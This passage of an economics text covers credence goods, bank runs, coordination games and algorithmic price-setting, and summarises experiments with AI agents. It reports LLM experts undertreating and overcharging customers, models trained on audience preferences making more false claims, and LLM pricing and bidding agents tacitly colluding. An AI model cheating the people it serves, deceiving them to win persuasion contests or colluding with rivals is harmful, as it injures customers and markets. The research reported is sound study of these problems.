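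Some economists reached the opposite conclusion. Prescott and Townsend (1984), in *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, applied the standard theory of competitive markets to these problems, and defenders of the invisible hand cited their work as proof that such markets are efficient. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, replied that their result for insurance in effect assumes that insurers can see everything else their customers buy. An insurer might want its customers to pay extra for cigarettes, but it can't stop them from buying cheaper ones elsewhere, whereas a government can tax every packet. Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994), in *Information and economic efficiency*, also traced the disagreement to different assumptions.

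The objection that governments may know too little to find the right tax is harder to answer. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledged much of it. To leave nobody worse off, a government has to know what kinds of consumers there are, though not who belongs to which kind, and it generally needs more goods to tax than there are kinds of consumers. Their simple rules also no longer apply when a market has several problems at once, and they left out politics. But they argued that a government can sometimes manage with less information. To judge a tax on alcohol, for example, it may only need to know how the tax affects accidents.

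The theorem removes the presumption that an unregulated market is efficient, but it gives no reason to presume that an actual government would do better. It also doesn't measure how much efficiency is lost, and Stiglitz conceded that nobody can be sure whether slightly imperfect information causes a small loss or a large one.

### When the expert who diagnoses also sells

The owner of a used car eventually learns whether it is a lemon, but buyers of some services may never find out whether they bought what they needed. If a mechanic recommends and fits a new gearbox and the car runs well, the customer still doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call these services credence goods, because buyers have to take the seller's word for what they need. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sell them too. Experts can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment),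 doing too much (overtreatment), or billing for work they never did (overcharging).

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested how AI agents behave in such a market, using GPT-5.1 for both the experts and the customers. Each market had four of each. A customer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts could tell which. Solving it was worth $10 to the customer. The expensive treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost $2 and solved only small problems. Experts posted a price for each treatment in whole dollars. Each customer then chose an expert or stayed out of the market and kept $1.60.

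In theory, self-interested agents should respond to the rules as follows:

- *No rules.* Experts always give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they will pay no more than $3 for an even chance of a solution. The market generates $12.
- *Verifiable treatment.* Customers can see which treatment they got, so experts must charge the price for that one. Prices of $3 and $7 earn the expert $1 either way, which leaves no reason to cheat. The market generates $24.
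- *Liability.* Experts must solve the problem. They can still overcharge, but competition brings the price down to $5, and the market again generates $24.

When the agents met only once and had no rules, the market broke down much as it does in Akerlof's model. Experts with no stated aim asked for about $5 and $8, and no customers came. Experts told to maximize the two sides' joint payoff attracted almost everyone, but charged so little that they lost money.

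Under liability, every customer entered the market, whatever aim the experts had. But experts with no stated aim charged about $8 for either treatment, leaving customers with $2, barely more than they would have had by staying out.

Verifiable treatment was less reliable, because customers looked at how high the prices were and ignored which treatment paid the expert more. Experts with no stated aim charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, earning $2 and $1 respectively. Every customer came, and the experts undertreated those with big problems. Experts told to maximize their own payoff charged $5 and $9, which earned them $3 either way, and no customers came. Those customers were right to stay away, since the experts mostly chose to cheat even though they gained nothing from it.

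### Reputation and repeated dealing among agents

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, but didn't test liability in them. Prices fell in the early rounds and customers started buying, but most of the cheating continued. The table shows how often experts undertreated customers with big problems. It includes results from a 2011 experiment in which people played nearly the same game. Reputation here means that customers could recognize an expert they had used before, but couldn't see how that expert had treated anyone else.

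| Experts | Neither | Reputation | Verifiable treatment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated aim | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation and verifiable treatment together halved undertreatment among people but had almost no effect on GPT-5.1 experts that pursued their own payoff. Reputation can discipline sellers only if buyers act on it, and the LLM customers kept buying as long as the price was low, even though they could tell immediately from an unsolved problem that the expert had undertreated them.

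The LLM customers also went to the same few experts. Experts who had any customers averaged about 1.5 each in the human markets and between 2.5 and 4 in the LLM markets. This may be largely because all the LLM customers were copies of one model given the same prices. Prices were also lower in the LLM markets than in the human ones, except when experts aimed for fairness.

Erlei and Meub also report that reputation cut the income of markets with self-interested experts from about $15 a round to under $10, but reputation probably had little to do with the drop. These experts gave everyone the cheap treatment with or without reputation, so income depended heavily on how many problems happened to be small. The customers' reported earnings imply that about 69 percent of treated problems were small without reputation and about 48 percent with it. A similar difference in the share of small problems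 probably explains why verifiable treatment seemed to lower income when experts had no stated aim. This doesn't affect the figures for undertreatment, which cover only big problems.

The experts' instructions mattered far more than the market's rules, but each expert's owner chooses those instructions. Without verifiable treatment, experts that maximized the joint payoff lost about $1 a round and fair-minded ones earned less than $1, while those with no stated aim earned about $2. With verifiable treatment, the fair-minded experts earned the most. A rule that does little to change dishonest agents may therefore still give owners a reason to deploy honest ones.

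The experiment tested only one model, in a game with the neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B" and instructions to find a strategy. The same model might be more honest if it were told it was advising a patient. Liability is also harder to enforce in real markets than in the experiment, because customers often can't prove that an expert cheated or was negligent.

### Models that learn to win people over

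Sellers compete through what they say as well as through prices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less truthful when they learn from what persuades an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news.

1. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two messages about it. Its instructions tell it to stay truthful.
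2. Twenty simulated readers, which are copies of GPT-4o mini with different biographies, choose the message they prefer and give their reasons.
3. The model trains on the winning message. In one version of the training, it also learns to predict the readers' comments.
4. The trained model competes against the original on new material, and GPT-4o checks both models' messages for false claims.

These are the results for the version that included the readers' comments:

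| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False claims before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

False claims became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Campaign messages also became more populist, and the populist share of Qwen's messages rose from 27 to 30 percent.

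El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, which is worrying but leaves most posts accurate. Lying also can't explain most of the models' success. After training, Llama made about 3 more misleading sales pitches per thousand but won 59 more contests per thousand than an even split would give, so it must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways. The false claims look more like a by-product of training on the preferences of readers who couldn't check the facts.

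The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. But they didn't receive the product or decide whether to buy from the same seller again. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize invented claims.

The rise in deception was less consistent when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of biographies. The trained models still won more often. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour fell slightly. The automatic checker's accuracy is also uncertain. Human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 messages in most categories, but 20 messages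 are too few to rule out a small error rate, and even a small one matters when only 1 or 2 percent of sales pitches contain false claims.

If every seller trained its model this way, their advantages over one another would largely cancel out, but the extra false claims would remain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. El and Zou warn of such a race to the bottom, though they tested trained models only against untrained ones.

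Liability could change the incentive. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou based their check for misleading pitches on it. A customer can easily disprove a claim about silicone once the case arrives, but would find it harder to hold a seller to "high-quality materials", a phrase that another trained model added to its pitch for the same case. Model providers can also refuse some kinds of training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to train GPT-4o mini, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

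## Bank runs: two equilibria for the same depositors

Bank depositors have a good equilibrium available to them, unlike Akerlof's car owners, whose trade unravelled at every price above zero. Depositors can leave their money in the bank and collect it later with interest. But they can also all rush to withdraw it, and ruin a bank that would have paid them. Economists call the run a coordination failure, because depositors are stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one.

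### A bank with 100 depositors

Banks lend money for years but promise to return deposits on demand. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, presents the standard model of how this leads to runs. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) works through the model with simple numbers.

Suppose 100 people have $1 each. They can put it into an investment that pays $2 after two years but only $1 if they cash it in after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, though nobody knows in advance who. If they invest on their own, those 25 get $1 each and the others get $2 each.

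A bank can offer everyone $1.28 after one year or $1.81 after two:

1. The 25 who need cash early withdraw $1.28 each, so the bank cashes in $32 of its investments.
2. The remaining $68 doubles to $136.
3. The other 75 depositors share this and get $1.81 each.

The average payment is $1.68, compared with $1.75 without the bank. Cautious people still prefer the bank, because they lose less if they turn out to need the money early.

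The bank can't tell who really needs cash, so it has to pay anyone who asks. The more people withdraw early, the less is left for those who wait.

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

If only the 25 withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the bank can pay $1.28 to at most 78 people. A depositor who expects all the others to withdraw will get nothing by waiting, so he withdraws too. If everyone expects a run, everyone withdraws, so the run is also a Nash equilibrium.

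The people, their needs and the bank's investments are the same in both equilibria. The depositors receive $168 altogether in the good equilibrium and $100 in the run. A depositor who doesn't know his place in the queue can expect about $1 from a run, which is less than even the early payment in the good equilibrium.

Withdrawing isn't always the better choice, unlike defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A depositor who can wait gains by withdrawing only if at least 57 others withdraw, so small doubts don't start a run. Diamond argued that a run starts only when nearly everyone sees something and knows that others have seen it. A false newspaper story can be enough, even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. He also thought banks were sensible to have large lobbies, because passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

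### The stag hunt

When a game has several equilibria, economists need another way to predict which one people will reach. They call this the problem of equilibrium selection and usually explain it with the stag hunt.

Ann and Ben each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and earns each $4. Either can catch a hare alone and earn $3. Anyone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, though they would each be a dollar better off with the stag.

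If Ann thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* to her on average, so she should hunt it only if *p* is above ¾. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for both hunters. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning hare is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experiment with human players, measures the risk by the range of beliefs for which stag is the better choice. Here, stag is better for only a quarter of the possible values of *p*. If a hare were worth $1, stag would be better for three-quarters of them, and the stag equilibrium would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

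Trust is harder in a larger group. If a hunt needs all ten hunters, and each of the other nine turns up with 90 percent probability, a hunter who turns up will succeed only 39 percent of the time.

Accidents also favour the safer equilibrium. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs and occasionally change their choice by mistake. When they all hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice, but when they all hunt hare, it takes about 75 to make stag the better choice. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) attributes the general result to Kandori and colleagues, who showed in 1993 that small, persistent shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

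In Diamond's bank, running is the safer equilibrium. If the depositors who could wait tossed coins to decide whether to withdraw, about 62 people in all would withdraw, and anyone still waiting would get only $1.09. Banks can survive anyway because depositors have seen their bank pay out every day and expect the others to stay.

### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied heavily on deposits above $250,000, the limit of American deposit insurance. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, managers concentrated on short-run profits and removed the hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. The run took place in March 2023:

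- On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it was selling securities and intended to raise new capital.
- On Thursday, depositors withdrew over $40 billion, or more than $27 million a minute if spread over 24 hours. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day.
- On Friday, California's banking regulator closed the bank.
- On Sunday, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that they would protect all depositors. (The FDIC is the agency that insures American bank deposits.)

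Actual and expected withdrawals together came to about two-thirds of the bank's assets at the end of 2021, a larger share than any bank keeps in cash.

The government also guaranteed deposits above the $250,000 limit, and customers could get their money on Monday. The FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, but it could make an exception here because the authorities decided that the failure threatened the whole banking system. socalTECH's *US Treasury Guarantees All SVB Deposits* (2023) reports that other banks would have to cover the fund's losses through a special charge. The Federal Reserve also offered banks a new source of emergency funding. These measures didn't stop all the withdrawals. First Republic, another California bank, lost more than $100 billion in deposits during the crisis, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report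 blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*.

### Panic and real losses

A run isn't always a coordination failure. When a bank has lost too much to repay everyone, even if they all wait, depositors are right to withdraw early, whatever they expect the others to do.

Silicon Valley Bank had real losses on its long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025) points out that depositors stayed while those losses were large, and ran only once public doubts about the bank made them expect others to run. The timing suggests that beliefs about other depositors mattered, but it doesn't show that the bank was sound, since some customers may have learned of the losses late.

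Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, use a model that separates the two causes. An investment fund has 50 investors with $1 each, and 30 of them can take their dollar out early. Each dollar the fund pays out early uses up $1.25 of its investments. With these figures, what investors should do depends on how much the fund's investments will return per dollar:

- Below $1, all 30 should leave, whatever the others do.
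- Above about $1.53, all 30 should stay, whatever the others do.
- In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying are both equilibria.

The middle range shrinks to a single cut-off if each investor has a slightly different, imprecise estimate of the return. An investor whose estimate is just above $1 knows that some others probably have estimates below $1 and will leave, so she leaves too. That gives investors with slightly higher estimates a reason to leave, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from $1.53, starting with investors who are sure to stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at about $1.14, and investors leave if their estimates are below that and stay if they are above it. If the true return is below $1, a run is a response to real losses. Between $1 and $1.14, a run is a panic, though it happens only because the fund is already fairly weak.

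The evidence from March 2023 fits this combined explanation. Rajan and Ruaño's *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites a study of payments data that found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks. A few large depositors drove the withdrawals, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. The paper also cites evidence that posts on Twitter sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

Some historical runs had little to do with panic about a bank or losses at it. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the American run of 1933 was a run on the dollar. People expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue it, so to get gold they withdrew money from banks they thought were sound.

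### Deposit insurance

A bank can try to prevent a run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. The others then know that they will each get $1.81 if they wait, so they have no reason to rush. This works if exactly 25 people need cash. If the number varies, the bank will sometimes turn away people who need their money.

Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises $1.28 to every depositor who withdraws early and $1.81 to every depositor who waits, however many withdraw early. If people believe the promise, those who can wait will wait, only 25 withdraw early, and the bank pays everyone from its own funds. This removes the bad equilibrium, and the government never has to pay. Diamond argued that governments are better placed than private companies to make this promise because they can raise taxes. A private insurer would need large reserves, or it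 might fail during a run.

When Rajan and Ruaño simulated the 2023 crisis with a language model playing the depositors, uninsured depositors were much more likely to withdraw their money than insured ones.

If the bank has made bad investments, somebody has to cover the loss even when nobody panics. Insurance can make such losses more likely. As Chicago Booth's account of the model explains, a bank may take excessive risks if it knows that they won't start a run. Suppose it owes insured depositors $102 and can choose between two uses of their money:

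| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Return | $105 | $130 or $60, equally likely |
| Average return | $105 | $95 |
| Owners' average profit | $3 | $14 |
| Insurer's average loss | $0 | $21 |

The risky loans are worse overall but better for the owners, who keep the gains and leave the insurer with the losses. Uninsured depositors who understood the plan would demand more interest or take their money elsewhere.

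This objection is sound in principle, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were largely uninsured, and the threat of a run still did little to limit the bank's risk-taking. Bank supervisors are supposed to limit the risks that insured depositors have no reason to watch, and they failed too. They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weaknesses. The rescue may also have weakened future discipline, since large depositors now have reason to expect the same protection at other banks.

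### When the parties want different good equilibria

Ann and Ben agree that hunting the stag is better, and depositors agree that the bank should survive. Coordination is harder when people disagree about which equilibrium is best.

In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, Ann and Ben want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. Going together is worth $2 to whoever gets their favourite and $1 to the other. Going alone is worth nothing. Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together. Both equilibria are Pareto efficient, so neither is better for both people, and neither is safer for both.

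There is also an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They meet only four times in nine and get 67 cents each on average. Either would be better off if both always went to the other's favourite.

If Ann buys her ticket first and tells Ben, he will join her. But Ben also wants to buy first so that Ann will join him, and if they both buy at once, each sits alone. Repetition may not help either, because it can be worth it for one of them to miss a concert to make the other give in later. The LLM traders who knew each other's exact values and costs lost deals in a similar way.

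Cleverer players won't necessarily do better, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. They need a shared rule for choosing, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Suppose Ann and Ben each value an evening of Bach at $2, while Ann values Stravinsky at $1 and Ben values it at $4. Stravinsky gives the larger total, and Bach gives the more equal split. Arguing about which rule to use raises the same problem, because Ann does better under one rule and Ben under the other. The article warns that AI systems from different developers might have incompatible standards of fairness, and might reject offers even when rejection would badly hurt both sides. It says reasonable agents might talk their way to a common rule, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such agents.

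### Whether AI agents find the better equilibrium

Language models vary more in how often they cooperate than in how often they coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent, and cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

Results for the stag hunt depend heavily on the setup. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, played a version in which everyone had to take part. They reached the good equilibrium almost regardless of how much they could see of each other's past choices. But in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of four never coordinated on the stag without communication, and succeeded 48.3 percent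 of the time when they could send each other one-word messages.

Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't talk may still coordinate if one option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on such tasks and found that the models often did as well or better, except where the answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge. Models have more trouble with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment where models coordinated significantly better when they had to predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

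*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in a bank run. In each test, fifteen depositors, all running on the same model, had about $1 each in a bank. They could withdraw at face value in any of 12 rounds or stay and earn 11.4 percent. The bank had to sell investments at a discount to pay people early, and by the experiment's figures it would fail once depositors had withdrawn about 57 percent of deposits.

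Fu and colleagues also tried three ways for depositors to commit to staying. The bank could pay them to promise, it could ask them to sign an agreement without payment, or they could form their own coalition. The table shows how often the bank survived in five runs.

| Model | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
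| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of banks that failed | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |

Paying depositors to stay helped least, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitments seem to have reassured other depositors. One Claude depositor that hadn't signed anything cited the total that others had committed and put its own chance of withdrawing at 5 percent.

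The design probably exaggerates how readily these models panic. Each round, agents gave a probability of withdrawing rather than a decision, and the software drew the outcome. An agent that gives 10 percent every round has a 72 percent chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds, so a bank full of such agents would usually fail without any panic. Agents' instructions also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk. Still, panic did spread in the simulations without commitments, where the average probability of withdrawing rose towards 53 percent. With coalitions, it stayed near 20 percent even among depositors who hadn't joined one.

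Anand and colleagues found that what agents know about the fund can matter as much as commitments. They had 30 copies of DeepSeek's 2025 model R1 choose whether to stay in the investment fund or leave. When all the copies knew the exact return and it was in the middle range, some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while others left to guard against the worst case. When each copy had its own imprecise estimate instead, they all reasoned in terms of a cut-off and behaved much as the theory predicts.

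Simpler programs that learned by trial and error did coordinate, but on the safer equilibrium. They all left whenever the return was below about $1.12. When the fund could also default, they left even at returns high enough that staying was the better choice whatever the others did. After a few early losses from staying, they tried it too rarely to learn that it earned more on average.

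## Pricing algorithms: when cooperation among sellers harms buyers

Rival sellers who cooperate by keeping prices up make their customers pay more, whereas depositors who cooperate by leaving their money in the bank make nobody else worse off. Collusion is cooperation among competitors that harms the people they deal with, whether or not there is an explicit agreement. Whether an equilibrium among sellers is good or bad depends on whether buyers' interests are counted.

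### The fishers' formula with customers added

The formula for the fishers' earnings also applies to firms that choose how much to produce. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838 for owners of mineral springs. Suppose bottling costs nothing and 1,000 people each want one bottle of water, with the most each would pay spread evenly from nothing to $1. If the springs together sell *Q* thousand bottles, the price is 1 − *Q* dollars, just as the return on fishing was 1 minus total effort. Each owner therefore chooses output the way a fisher chose effort.

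The difference is that water has buyers, whose gains count towards total surplus too.

| Sellers | Bottles sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50¢ | $250 | $125 | $375 |
| 2 | 667 | 33¢ | $222 | $222 | $444 |
| 5 | 833 | 17¢ | $139 | $347 | $486 |
| 10 | 909 | 9¢ | $83 | $413 | $496 |
| 100 | 990 | 1¢ | $10 | $490 | $500 |

As more sellers enter the market, their profit shrinks towards zero, just as it did on the lake. But buyers gain more than the sellers lose, so competition leads to a good outcome here even though it ruins a fishery.

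If Ann and Ben own the only two springs, they can earn $28 more between them by selling 250 bottles each instead of 333, but the buyers lose $97. Nobody gets the other $69, because people who would have paid between 33 and 50 cents a bottle now go without. Ann and Ben don't need to talk to arrange this. If they care enough about future profits, the threat of going back to 333 bottles can keep them both at 250, as it did for the fishers.

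LLM agents can also restrict competition when they choose quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several goods to produce and divided the market between them.

### How a program can learn to keep prices high

Most pricing software chooses prices rather than quantities. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs that set prices can come to collude without being told to. Two firms sold similar but not identical products, so the cheaper firm attracted more customers but not all of them. Each unit cost $1 to make. If the firms met only once, both would charge about $1.47 in the Nash equilibrium (the single-round price). A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

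With 100 potential customers per round, the firms' profits would be as follows:

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 each |
| One cuts to $1.66, the other stays at $1.92 | $41 and $20 |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 each |

A firm that cuts its price gains about $7 in that round. If its rival responds by going back to $1.47 for good, the firm that made the cut loses more than $11 in every later round. Cutting the price is then a mistake for any firm that values the next round at more than about 40 percent of the current one.

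Calvano and colleagues' programs had to discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error:

1. A program remembers only the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, it can face 225 situations. In each situation it keeps a score for each price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 scores.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random. Random choices become rarer over time.
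3. After each round, it updates the score of the price it charged. The new score is (1 − *α*) × the old score + *α* × (the profit + *δ* × the best score in the new situation). Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* is the weight on the future.

Programs following this procedure can keep prices high without any instruction to cooperate. The scores depend on the rival's last price, so a program can end up charging a high price after both sellers have priced high and a low price after the rival has cut. When its rival behaves this way, a program that cuts its price gets one good round followed by several poor ones, and its score for cutting falls. Each program then keeps its price high because of how the other would respond to a cut.

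Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 percent is the single-round profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit. The programs reached 70 to 90 percent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the market the researchers studied most closely, two programs reached 85 percent, three reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, four or more sellers almost never colluded without communicating, though in some later experiments they did.

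High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too. From a starting price of $1.78, for example, it dropped to about $1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and usually returned to their original prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. This punishment is milder than the endless one that Ann and Ben threatened on the lake. Programs that experiment at random would soon set off an endless punishment by accident.

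Further evidence is that the programs colluded when collusion could work and otherwise priced competitively. When they gave little weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16 percent, and most of that could have come from having only 15 prices to choose from. The gain was also small when they couldn't remember past prices and so couldn't punish anyone.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years to do the same, although the programs began raising prices long before they settled. They were also trained against one particular opponent in a market that stayed the same. When another firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 percent, and price cuts were often profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish,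 Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists long, costly training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as the main reasons to doubt that firms would use such programs.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data and also lets the software track every rival.

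The stations didn't disclose whether they used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred this from their pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. If the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

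Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't; for example, a station might adopt it because business is already improving. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software. This method works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margins solely through the software, which is plausible but hard to prove.

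On this basis, the software raised margins by about 15 percent. (The price at the pump rose by much less, because most of it covers fuel and tax.) The pattern across local markets is more revealing than the average:

- Where a station had no local competitor, the effect was much weaker. If the software worked only by predicting demand better, a local monopolist should have gained from it too.
- In an early version by Assad and colleagues, margins in areas with two stations didn't change when one adopted, but rose 28 percent when both did.
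- In the later results, areas with two or three stations saw margins rise by almost 40 percent when all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did.

Where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase. Faster matching makes it pointless for a station to cut its price first, even though drivers might welcome the matching cuts.

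This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but how it did so is less clear because the researchers couldn't see which software each station used. Rivals with separate programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or they may have bought the same program and so let one supplier set all their prices. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the estimated average rise in margins went from 9 percent in the early version of the paper to 15 percent later.

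### Language models that set prices

A large language model needs no training in a particular market, so it avoids the main practical problem with Calvano and colleagues' programs. Fish and colleagues put pairs of LLM agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent was given its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

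All the agents had instructions to make long-run profit their top priority. Fish and colleagues then varied the sentences that followed:

- The *profit wording* repeated the goal and told the agent not to do anything that would "undermine profitability".
- The *undercutting wording* suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

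Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each wording, using GPT-4. Over the last 50 rounds, prices with the undercutting wording averaged $1.69, well above the single-round price of $1.47. Prices with the profit wording were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum. Agents with each wording answered yes every time they were asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the difference in prices wasn't due to a difference in knowledge.

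The agents' notes partly explain these prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the round. This raised the agent's price by about 4 cents on average, while a note about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. But 4 cents is a small part of the gap between these prices and $1.47.

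It's less clear that the agents were colluding in the way Calvano and colleagues' programs were. After a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profit wording charged only about 1 cent less in the next round, and one with the undercutting wording hardly reacted. When the two kinds of agent met, the one with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more, so the one with the profit wording didn't punish its rival enough to make undercutting a bad idea. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should also have made the threat of a price war less effective, but when Fish and colleagues told agents with the undercutting wording to do this, prices stayed the same.

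The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. Prices averaged $1.79, and profits were about 43 percent of the way from the single-round level to the monopoly level. Results vary between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the wording had the same effect, although prices were lower. The share of markets that ended above the single-round price was 76 percent with the profit wording and 29 percent with the undercutting wording, which produced an average price below the single-round price.

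The language of the instructions may matter too. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a similar market in English and Portuguese and found that the language affected the outcome.

Buyers can also collude against sellers. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have left neither with much profit. The agents bid almost the full value when reminded that higher bids win more often. But when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below that value, and each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value at the auctioneer's expense.

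### When sellers can write to each other

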